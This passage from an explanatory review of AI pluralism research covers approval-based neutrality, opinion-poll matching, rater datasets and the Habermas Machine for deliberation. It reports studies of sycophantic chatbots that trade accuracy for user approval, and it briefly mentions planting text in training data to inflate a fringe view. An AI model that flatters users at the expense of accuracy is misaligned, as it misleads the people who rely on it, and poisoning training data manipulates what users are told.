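Besides approval, participants rated whether the answer was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well. They also rated whether they could trust the AI and would use it again. All seven ratings correlated, most of them strongly, and they produced similar frontiers. The researchers conclude that the ratings measure a single underlying attitude, much as earlier studies found for ratings of news on accuracy, fairness and completeness.

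That is a problem for measures that depend on one such question. OvertonBench counts a viewpoint as covered if the people who hold it feel represented. If people feel represented mostly because they like the answer, the score may be a poor measure of which viewpoints the answer sets out.

Stray originally treated the distinction as essential. Surveys in the 2025 proposal would ask people whether an answer fairly represented their view among others, not whether it was the text they wanted. The 2026 results rely mainly on plain approval, which the researchers justify by pointing to the strong correlations.

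The correlations may overstate how similar the questions are, though. Participants answered them on the same screen, and many had just read a one-sided answer. People will probably give an argument high ratings on every question if it supports their side and low ratings if it opposes it. This would make the ratings correlate even if people can tell fairness from approval. A better check would use only the balanced answers, and other researchers could run it because the dataset is public.

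Readers approved of a balanced answer about 8% less than an answer for their own side, but rated it at most 2% less fair. Perhaps people can recognise an answer as fair without liking it much. But these readers also rated a one-sided argument for their own position at least as fair as an answer that included both sides.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern in conversations. Across three experiments, 3,285 people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Readers are therefore poor judges of whether an answer treats their opponents fairly. Maximum equal approval is less affected by this bias than a rating from one group, because the opponents rate the answer too.

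### Approval is not accuracy

People can also approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues expect this to happen less when both sides judge, since each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They cite *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people with strong political motives may often be more accurate fact-checkers. But PARETO's participants judged whether they approved of an answer, not whether it was true. Neither side would object to an error that both believe, either. Stray and colleagues leave to future work whether their criterion makes answers more accurate.

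Naveed and Fain (2026) give some reason for doubt in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers. The model finished with 81.9% of its answers correct when told to put accuracy above agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to put agreement first.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one version of the model. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect and the version that put agreement first 4.47. They also trusted the accurate version less than the version with no special instructions (3.73 against 4.26).

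Naveed and Fain's results show that a user's approval of a chatbot is poor evidence of its accuracy. The results don't refute the idea that needing approval from two opposing sides keeps an answer honest, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate questions, not in the policy discussions, and no opponents rated the same replies.

Accuracy matters less in PARETO than it would elsewhere, because the researchers chose disputes about values. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), an earlier research plan, would have included factual questions with a widely accepted answer. The researchers now argue that most real controversies mix facts with values, and that people often disagree about which sources to believe. That is true of many disputes, but it doesn't solve the problem of plain factual mistakes. If opponents of the car-free plan wrongly think it will keep ambulances out, correcting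 them could lower their approval, so an answer that left the mistake alone might be rated more neutral.

Stray considers the extreme case of flat-earth belief. Most users don't need to hear the arguments that the earth is flat, but Stray would include them for a user who believes them, hoping the user will find the arguments for a round earth more convincing.

### Positions that are not a side

Every issue in PARETO has two sides. A resident who wants car-free streets with exemptions would have to pick a side, and the result would not show whether the answer addressed exemptions. OvertonBench's participants formed six groups on the single issue of gun control.

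Stray and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing the sides from data on public opinion. In a population of *n* people with *k* sides, their method guarantees representation to every group of at least *n/k* people whose opinions are similar enough. Stray thinks testers can handle perhaps three to five groups. With five sides in a city of 100,000, a group would need 20,000 like-minded people to be guaranteed representation, and the association of residents with limited mobility might well fall short. The method also depends on honest counts, and Stray warns that someone could plant text in a model's training data to make a fringe position look popular.

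Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal sides equally preserves the existing balance of power. The researchers reply that their rule gives a small side as much weight as a large one, that openly favouring the weaker side could drive the stronger side away from the shared source, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. The extra weight helps a minority only if it counts as a side.

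### Who speaks for each side

The scores also depend on which members of a side take part. The researchers recruited 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, and the sample was mostly female and fairly young. Age, sex, ethnicity and employment made little difference to the ratings. However, the survey recorded which side people took but not how strongly they felt.

The share of mild opponents in the sample could change the result. Suppose supporters of the car-free plan rate an answer 0.68, mild opponents rate it 0.75 and firm opponents rate it 0.45. If half of the opponents in the sample are mild, the opponents' average is 0.60 and the gap between the two sides is 0.08. If 80% are mild, the opponents' average is 0.69 and the gap shrinks to 0.01. The same answer looks lopsided in the first sample and almost balanced in the second. Asking people how strongly they hold their position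 and reporting firm and mild opponents separately would reveal the difference.

### Trust beyond a single answer

The original purpose was to provide a source that both sides of a dispute continue to trust. Trust ratings correlated with approval, which Stray and colleagues take as evidence that their criterion serves that purpose. But participants gave those ratings after reading a short answer to someone else's question. They were also less likely to agree that they could trust the AI than that its answer was fair.

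Someone who approves of a balanced answer might still prefer a chatbot that takes their side. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged them, although none of the reported comparisons involved a balanced chatbot. To test lasting trust, researchers could give people on both sides of the car-free dispute a balanced chatbot and a partisan one for several months, and record which they kept using, especially after an answer they disliked.

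They would also need to survey opinions before and after. Stray planned such surveys in 2025, but the PARETO study did not include them. A chatbot that both sides trust may be more persuasive, and approval ratings would not show which way it moved the city's vote.

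## Opinion surveys and feedback datasets: giving groups a voice

A group too small to count as a side in PARETO needs other ways to be heard. The association of residents with limited mobility may be one such group.

The association's members could have a voice in three senses. Their views could appear in a chatbot's answers, their ratings could shape its training, or they could challenge how the developer builds it. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, a chatbot might describe the association's objections accurately because its training data included local news reports, even if no member ever rated an answer and the developer ignores complaints.

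### Matching a model to opinion polls

Researchers often compare a model's answers with opinion polls to learn whose views the answers reflect. Distributional pluralism requires a close match between the two.

Two datasets from 2023 established this approach. OpinionQA uses questions from the American Trends Panel, a US survey by the Pew Research Center, and lets researchers compare models' answers with those of groups defined by age, party, religion or income. Santurkar and colleagues, who created the dataset, found substantial gaps between models' answers and the opinions of demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA gives the share of respondents in different countries who chose each answer. The models Santurkar and colleagues tested are long out of date, but researchers still use both datasets.

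A common measure of the gap is *total variation distance*:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here *P(y)* is the share of people who give answer *y*, and *Q(y)* is the share of the model's answers that are *y*. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if people and the model have no answer in common. Suppose 50% of residents want broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want exemptions and 20% want to keep current access, while a model gives these answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2, so a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents' shares.

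Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups, in which the model swaps 80% and 20% support, shows how a distance of zero can hide large errors:

First group: ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6

Second group: ½ × (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6

Whole population: ½ × (|0.5 − 0.5| + |0.5 − 0.5|) = 0

The distance can also be small even when a model omits an opinion entirely. If people split 70–20–10 across three answers and a model's answers split 70–30–0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten prefers. A model whose answers split 80–10–10 is at the same distance and gives all three answers.

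Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, found a related problem in real data from OpinionQA. One of their baselines ignored who the respondent was and used the whole sample's answer shares for everybody. Its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demographic groups' real answers was only 0.0071, compared with 0.1688 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before any extra training. But the baseline's correlation with the real differences between groups was about zero (−0.001), while Qwen3-4B's was 0.218.

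The baseline's distance was so low because most groups answered most questions much like everybody else. Measuring each group separately would expose the error in Wu and Bodhwani's example, but when the real differences are small, testers also need to check whether a model gets them right.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to do this with a reward for each simulated answer:

Reward = share of the group that gave the answer − share of the model's recent answers for that group

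If 30% of Republicans chose an answer and the model has recently given it for 20% of simulated Republicans, giving that answer earns a reward of 0.1. If the model starts to overuse the answer, the reward becomes negative. Combining this reward with one for predicting each person's actual answer raised the correlation with group differences to 0.329 and lowered the average distance to 0.068, which was still far higher than the baseline's. A version trained only to match answer shares had a distance of 0.0075 but a correlation of 0.077. A developer who measured only the distance would therefore choose a model that barely distinguishes one group from another.

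### How close models come

The broadest comparison is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Their score compares the model's distance from people with the distance of a guess *U* that gives every option an equal share:

Score = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100, and giving every answer an equal share scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Developers have since replaced all the leading models in the test, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

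The pattern behind the scores may hold longer than the scores themselves. Sorensen and colleagues found that alignment training usually made models match surveys less closely. Hu and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved the match on questions where people mostly agree but worsened it on questions that divide them, which are where a group most needs a voice. Models also simulated specific groups less accurately than whole populations, especially groups defined by religion or ideology.

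Newer, specialised models do better on some tasks. General-purpose models that simulate people tend to give answers that are too similar, which inflates effect sizes (*d*) because *d* grows as the spread of answers shrinks. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Chiron, on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results. In simulations of experiments it had not seen, its estimates of *d* were off by 0.22 on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models. These were social science experiments, so Chiron might not do as well on a poll about car-free streets.

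*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a test closer to the city's situation, using 22 survey questions on subjects such as public transport and vacant lots. The researchers published their plan in advance. A model with no special training ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But on 20 of the 22 questions, the share of simulated respondents choosing each answer differed detectably from the share of people who chose it. Training on earlier survey data made the spread of answers more realistic, but the shares still differed on at least 21 questions.

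How researchers word the prompt also affects how closely models match survey results. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models either gave a single answer as a member of a group or estimated what share of the group would give each answer. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the estimated shares differed from the real ones by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for the single answers. The gap between the two methods was wider on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, at about 0.04 for estimated shares and 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers. Models seem to contain more information about public opinion than their single answers reflect, at least for well-known surveys whose results may be in their training data.

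### Opinion shares when each user gets one answer

A chatbot that gives one position on car-free streets at a time can match the city's opinion shares perfectly, but a resident who asks usually reads only one answer, so the position they see is random. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this randomness is undesirable when a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour.

Small groups do worst under this arrangement. If 2% of residents share the association's view, 98% of users never read it.

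Scoring each answer separately would not solve the problem. When an answer gives only one position, its total variation distance from the distribution of residents' views is 1 minus that position's share. With residents split 50–30–20, the distance is 0.5 for broad expansion, 0.7 for exemptions and 0.8 for current access. The most common position always has the smallest distance, so a developer who minimised the distance would remove every other view.

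A better option is for the chatbot to tell every user, in a single answer, what share of residents holds each position and the reasons for each. *When Synthetic Users Fail* suggests that models are better at stating shares than at imitating them. But the 22-question test shows why a chatbot should take the figures from a real poll, give the poll's date and sample size, and say so when no such poll exists.

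Stating what share of people hold each view can also mislead readers, who may treat a popular view as correct or dismiss the association's objection because only 2% hold it, even if the objection is that its members could no longer reach their homes. How well an assistant gives a group a voice depends more on whether its answers include the group's view and reasons than on how often they do. Matching shares makes more sense for simulating surveys, but even there, Ma and colleagues warn that models cannot replace collecting data from people.

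### Range in open-ended writing

Polls offer a fixed list of answers, while a resident writing to the council can say something that no pollster thought of. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, proposed a way to compare models with people on open-ended tasks without listing the possible answers first. Unlike OvertonBench, which counts the viewpoints in one answer, they counted how many individual human responses a large set of model responses came close to:

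Model coverage = human responses with a model response nearby / all human responses

In-boundary rate = model responses with a human response nearby / all model responses

They illustrate this with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using it as a lash. The model's ideas match the first three human ideas but not the belt, so its coverage is 3/4. Two of its three ideas match a human idea, and the lash doesn't, so its in-boundary rate is 2/3.

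Software matches responses by placing each one at a point in space, with similar meanings close together. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each human response to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour, and used the median as the cutoff for "nearby".

Five open models listed uses for objects, named unrelated words and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. On average, they covered 0.35, 0.39 and 0.47 of the range of human responses on the three tasks, while a second group of human responses of the same size covered 0.89 on each. Sampling more randomly raised the models' coverage to between 0.50 and 0.55, but more of their responses fell outside the human range. Adding responses from more models raised coverage by smaller and smaller amounts.

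The models did worst on unusual human responses. The fan fiction passages they missed were more likely to have fragmentary prose and characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

The framework doesn't record who wrote each response, however, so an unusual response may not come from a minority group. The software may also place two letters about car-free streets close together because they share a topic, even if one supports the plan and the other opposes it. A city that used the framework would need to check for this before drawing conclusions about whose views a model leaves out. The tested models were also fairly small. Larger ones might cover more of the range of human responses, although Yang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the larger models they tried.

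### Speaking for a group on request

Steerable pluralism offers a voice on request, because a group's view appears when a user asks for it. Wu and Bodhwani propose a test of whether naming the group brings the model closer to its members:

Improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(prompted answers, group's answers)

*D* can be any distance between sets of shares, such as total variation. Suppose 20% of wheelchair users want broad expansion, 50% want exemptions and 30% want to keep current access. By default, a model gives these answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, which is a distance of 0.4 from the group's views. When asked to speak as a wheelchair user, it gives them 0%, 20% and 80% of the time. The distance rises to 0.5, so the improvement is −0.1. The prompt changed the model's answers a lot but moved them further from what wheelchair users want.

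Real models make similar mistakes. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that, of five models asked to answer as members of demographic groups, two were further from the groups' real opinions than a random baseline was. The models also described nonbinary people in less varied language than they used for most other groups, and with more words that set them apart.

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' associations with images. People's responses varied widely within each group and overlapped a lot between groups. When a model was prompted with an identity such as "You are a Republican", its responses were much more alike, and in some tasks they separated the groups into sharply distinct stereotypes. Giving the model some of a real person's own associations made its responses more varied, but still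 less varied than people's.

A more detailed prompt can cause the opposite error. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to answer survey questions as people from different countries. They measured the differences between countries in the simulated answers as a percentage of the differences in real answers.

The figure was between 184% and 501% when the prompt named only the country, so the models exaggerated national differences. It fell to between 14% and 59% when the prompt also described a person's beliefs, personality and social life in detail. Part of that drop may come from the study's design, because the researchers' software drew the personal details without regard to the country.

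The detailed prompts mostly scored best on the usual measures of distance from each country's real answers. A developer who relied on those measures would have chosen the method that did most to erase differences between countries. The percentage also has a weakness, because it measures only the size of the differences. It could stay at 100% even if a model swapped Kenyans' and Germans' opinions.

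All these comparisons concern the answers a group gives, not whether a model gives the group's reasons in a way its members would accept. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) went a little further in a study of Singapore. Three annotators, all Singaporeans or long-term residents, compared responses that models had written in the role of particular subgroups. An AI judge agreed with the annotators fairly well on whether a response matched the values people had reported in surveys (a kappa of 0.63), but only weakly on whether the tone and reasoning seemed authentic (0.32).

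Automated judges are therefore least reliable on the question that matters most to the association. Its members could themselves rate what a model writes in their name, much as OvertonBench's participants rated how well answers represented them.

### Whose ratings, and of what

Developers commonly train chatbots by showing people several replies to the same message and asking which is best. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the chosen ones. The people who rate replies therefore have some influence over the answers every later user gets.

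PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to broaden the group of people who rate AI replies. About 1,500 people rated replies from 21 models, often in conversations about values. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see who preferred what.

But raters can choose only from the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If raters see only secular replies, their ratings can't show that anyone wanted a faith-based one.

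To find out how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, such as travel tips and help with writing. The researchers had prepared most of the replies to differ in values, either from traditional to secular or from security to self-expression.

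People within each country differed widely in what they chose. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' replies were on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

The usual way of producing replies for raters, which is to run a model several times on the same message with some randomness, makes this worse. Each run is independent, so the model tends to give its most common kind of reply every time in slightly different words. Among sets of four replies, on average only 15% contained a traditional one and 30% contained one that emphasised security. More randomness did not reliably help, because it can change the wording of replies without changing the values they express.

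To address this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for all four replies at once, with an instruction that the replies should "represent diverse values". The model could then avoid repeating itself. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a security-focused reply rose to 53%.

They also used the requests in PRISM to test whether models could learn from the more varied replies. Models trained on the original replies from 21 models adopted a chosen set of values barely more often than chance, while models trained on varied replies from a single model did so in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A language model both chose the preferred replies and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that varied replies make a preference learnable, but it didn't test whether any group of people liked the trained model better.

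The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset that is larger than PRISM and covers more languages.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated replies | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons between replies | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People per message | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 messages |
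| Written feedback | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

Having several people rate the same replies helps give groups a voice. If only one person rates a reply about car-free streets, a developer can't tell whether their objection is unusual or whether most wheelchair users would share it. The written explanations also help, because a member of the association could reject a reply and add that it left out taxis.

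The people who rated replies for Community Alignment worked through a data-labelling platform. Only a subset of 2,215 of them is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and that subset is not balanced by disability. A developer who wanted the association to influence the data would probably have to recruit its members directly.

### What changes when other people's ratings count

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who does the rating. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot replies on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. All the replies concerned gender and came from a model without safety filtering, so some were offensive.

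Groups judged the same replies differently. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings and probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on each group's ratings separately. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3 to 4 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's ratings.

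A group's ratings can change how a model behaves. But GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies, and no participant saw them. Black participants had found more of the original replies emotionally aware, which suggests they had a different standard. A model trained on their ratings could meet that standard and still score lower on GPT-4o-mini's. To learn whether the training gave Black participants a voice, the researchers would need to ask them to rate the new replies.

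People within each group also disagreed with one another. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. A developer who trains a model on "women's ratings" still has to decide what to do when women disagree.

The researchers compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters. The table shows what each method would keep if three people rated a reply's toxicity 5, 2 and 2 out of 5, and how much training with that method reduced toxicity.

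| Method | What training uses | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5, 2 and 2 | −0.242 |
| Average | 3 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 5, if that person came first | −0.146 |
| Full agreement only | Nothing | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information, which supports Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument that discarding disagreement makes systems less accurate.

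The result for averaging complicates this conclusion. Averaging reduces three ratings to one number, which hides any disagreement from the model, but it worked about as well as keeping every rating. Performance seems to depend on whether the person who found the reply toxic still affects the result. Requiring full agreement unsurprisingly did poorly, since people disagreed in about 85% of cases, which leaves little to train on.

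Giving the minority a stronger voice does not always lower toxicity. In the example, keeping every rating helps the person who gave a 5. If that person had given a 1 and the others had given 4s, the same method would pull the model towards tolerating the reply. Whether a developer should allow this is a question about aggregation rules, the procedures for turning many people's ratings into one choice.

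### Power over the categories

Ali and colleagues' participants judged how toxic a reply was, but the researchers chose toxicity as one of the five things to rate. Zhang and colleagues likewise chose the values on which their replies differed. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that having researchers make these choices limits how much voice such methods can provide.

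Mushkani distinguishes *outcome pluralism*, which concerns the diversity of a system's outputs, from *procedural pluralism*, which requires that the people affected have power over the system's categories, evidence and revision. A chatbot could explain car-free streets from ten perspectives that all treat accessibility as a matter of ramps and kerbs. If members of the association think accessibility also means being able to rely on a taxi, those ten perspectives will not help them, and they need a way to change how the system defines accessibility.

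Three of Mushkani's own urban projects illustrate the problem. One trained an image generator to design inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including accessibility, safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images 37,710 times. Training used majority votes to turn these judgments into preferences for one image over another. In later comparisons, people favoured the trained model more often than the original, but they often chose neither. A neutral choice might mean that an image was better for safety and worse for access, or that nobody could tell from a picture, but the training method could not use that information.

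In another project, a model trained on residents' ratings estimated how inclusive streets were from about 45,000 images. Participants had connected inclusivity with access, safety, acceptance and belonging, but a model given only images can end up judging how a street looks and miss problems such as a delivery van that blocks a ramp every morning.

Mushkani uses the term *ontological flattening* for when a developer turns a contested idea into a fixed category, loses the disagreement about it, and gives the people affected no way to challenge the result. Some simplification is unavoidable, because a model can't learn from ratings without categories. Mushkani accepts it when the developer limits how the system is used, explains the choice, records dissent and allows appeals.

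The argument identifies a real gap in the other methods, but the evidence for it is limited. Mushkani chose the three projects to illustrate the theory, and all of them concern images of cities. The proposed remedy, an audit of who had power at each stage of development, has not yet been shown to improve any system. Participation can also become a burden if a developer expects disabled residents to attend unpaid workshops every time it updates a model. And groups should not get every category they ask for. Mushkani gives the example of a definition of safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a danger.

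### Evidence that a group had influence

A developer can fairly easily test whether the association's ratings influence a model by training one version with them and another without them, then comparing the answers. If the answers are the same, the ratings had no effect, however many members took part.

Showing that people influenced the system's design requires different evidence. For Mushkani's audit, a developer would have to produce the reasons for its categories, the alternatives it considered, a log of disputed categories and a record of its responses. The audit also covers what participants had the power to do. A workshop shows that people could speak, but not that they could pause a release, appeal to a named person or require a formal review before the system went ahead.

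Suppose the association complains that the chatbot lists wheelchair users among opponents of car-free streets, although many of them would accept the plan with exemptions. An outsider could check the developer's records to see when the complaint arrived, who decided what to do about it, and whether the developer changed the chatbot's instructions, training data or test questions.

The outsider would then compare two versions of the chatbot that differ only in that change, because a new model might describe wheelchair users differently for unrelated reasons. Members of the association would rate answers from both versions without knowing which was which. If they rated the new answers no better, the developer would have responded to the complaint without fixing the problem.

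One successful complaint would still be weak evidence that the association has power, since the developer might accept only requests it had no reason to refuse. So the log should include the complaints the developer rejected and why. The strongest evidence would be a case where the developer first refused, the association appealed, and the developer then had to change the chatbot.

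## The Habermas Machine: helping a group reach a decision

Even if the association of residents with limited mobility gets the chatbot corrected, the town council still has to pass a plan for the streets. To do that, the council needs a text that people with opposing views can accept.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that drafts such texts. The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system acts as a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes wording to everyone. The participants never speak to one another.

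### From private opinions to a group statement

Suppose five residents use the system to discuss whether the city should expand car-free streets.

1. Each resident privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads the five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each resident would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that resident wrote.
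4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes and elects a winner. It repeats the process to get several winning statements.
5. The residents rank these statements themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each resident privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the residents rank those too.
7. Each resident chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

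Each question takes about 15 minutes. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. Tessler and colleagues trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings.

Several members of the team later reassessed the system with new co-authors. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed. The system's success therefore depends heavily on the aggregation rule that picks the winning statement.

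### Three rules and three winners

Suppose the system predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly three residents would agree with each of three statements. Amir and Beth support car-free streets. Carla can't walk far and relies on lifts from her daughter, whose car would not be exempt.

| Statement | Amir | Beth | Carla | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the centre to private cars | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
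| Close it, but exempt taxis and disabled drivers | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Try one street for a year, then decide | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |

In head-to-head votes, full closure beats each of the other statements by two votes to one. The statement with exemptions has the highest average. The one-year trial wins if only the least satisfied person's opinion counts. The opinions are the same in all three cases, and each rule can reasonably be defended.

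The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats all the others wins, so here the method would choose full closure. It has further steps for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

This method prevents near-duplicate drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose the system drafts two almost identical versions of full closure. If people could vote only for their favourite, Amir might pick one version and Beth the other, and each would tie with Carla's choice. In paired comparisons, both versions still beat the one-year trial.

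An earlier version of the system used predicted ratings instead. Its rules for combining them ranged from taking the average (a utilitarian rule) to taking the least satisfied person's rating (a Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls). In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues point out that such rules assume strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that they may reward exaggeration. If Amir's ratings became 10, 6 and 5, full closure would have the highest average, but the ranked election would not change because he would still rank the statements in the same order.

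Rankings have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how strongly people feel. Carla's 1 out of 10 counts only as a third place, even if full closure would leave her unable to reach the centre. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, object to treating people's rankings equally when their stakes differ. Their proposal would help Carla, but somebody would have to decide how much each person has at stake, and Amir could claim that traffic fumes make his asthma worse.

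### What happened in the groups

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Most groups had about five members.

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI against human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | People preferred the AI statement 56% of the time |
| Main experiments | 1,692 in 349 groups | 64% to 68% of choices favoured the revised statement over the first |
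| Revision with and without critiques | 245 in 50 groups | People ranked statements higher if the system had seen their critiques |
| Reading opinions without a mediator | 372 in 75 groups | No detectable change in agreement |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement rose, as in the main experiments |

The 56% is a modest lead over amateur mediators. The researchers picked one member of each group at random to mediate, gave them some training and offered a bonus for winning statements. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but its ratings showed no detectable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

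Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about 8 points in the main experiments. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

People who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change, so exposure to other views does not explain it. Groups converged to a similar extent when human mediators wrote the preferred statement, so the AI may not be essential, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

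To see how much weight minorities had, the researchers used software that places each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated how far the minority's opinions pulled the group statement in its direction. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, exactly proportional, and 0.36 after the critiques. If every majority opinion were at 1 and every minority opinion at −1, the statement would move from 0.42 to 0.28:

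Before critiques: 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × (−1) = 0.42

After critiques: 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × (−1) = 0.28

The critiques therefore moved the group statements towards the minority's view, but people's own opinions tended to move towards the majority's. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The measure for statements tracks only their position, so a revised statement could move towards Carla's side without mentioning her daughter's car.

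The virtual citizens' assembly tested the system on a sample that matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements caused these shifts. But the sessions had none of the expert testimony that is part of a normal citizens' assembly, and the system does not check facts. If all five residents wrongly think the plan will keep ambulances out, the group statement may repeat the mistake.

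None of these groups made a decision, either. Tessler and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. A resident who learned how the system works could misstate their opinion to shift the text toward what they want.

They also warn that in large groups, a system built to maximise endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground first at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level. The plan is untested, and it carries a risk for small groups. If 20 members of the association sat at 20 different tables, each would be one person in ten, and their objection might drop out of every table's statement and never reach the second level.

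### One statement or several

In *Generative Social Choice*, first released in 2023, Fish, Gölz and colleagues aim instead for a set of statements that represents groups in proportion to their size. If *n* people get *k* statements, each statement should represent about *n/k* of them, the same threshold that Stray and colleagues suggest for choosing the sides of a dispute. A language model writes a statement that a group of that size would strongly agree with. The software then sets those people aside and repeats the process with everyone else. A model also predicts how much each person would agree with statements they haven't seen.

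Suppose 100 residents split 50–30–20 between broad expansion, exemptions and current access, and the council asks for five statements. Each statement represents 20 people, so even the smallest camp is large enough to get its own. If the council asks for only one statement, *n/k* is 100 and the guarantee covers no group smaller than all 100 residents. If two of the 100 belong to the association, the council would need 50 statements for the guarantee to cover them.

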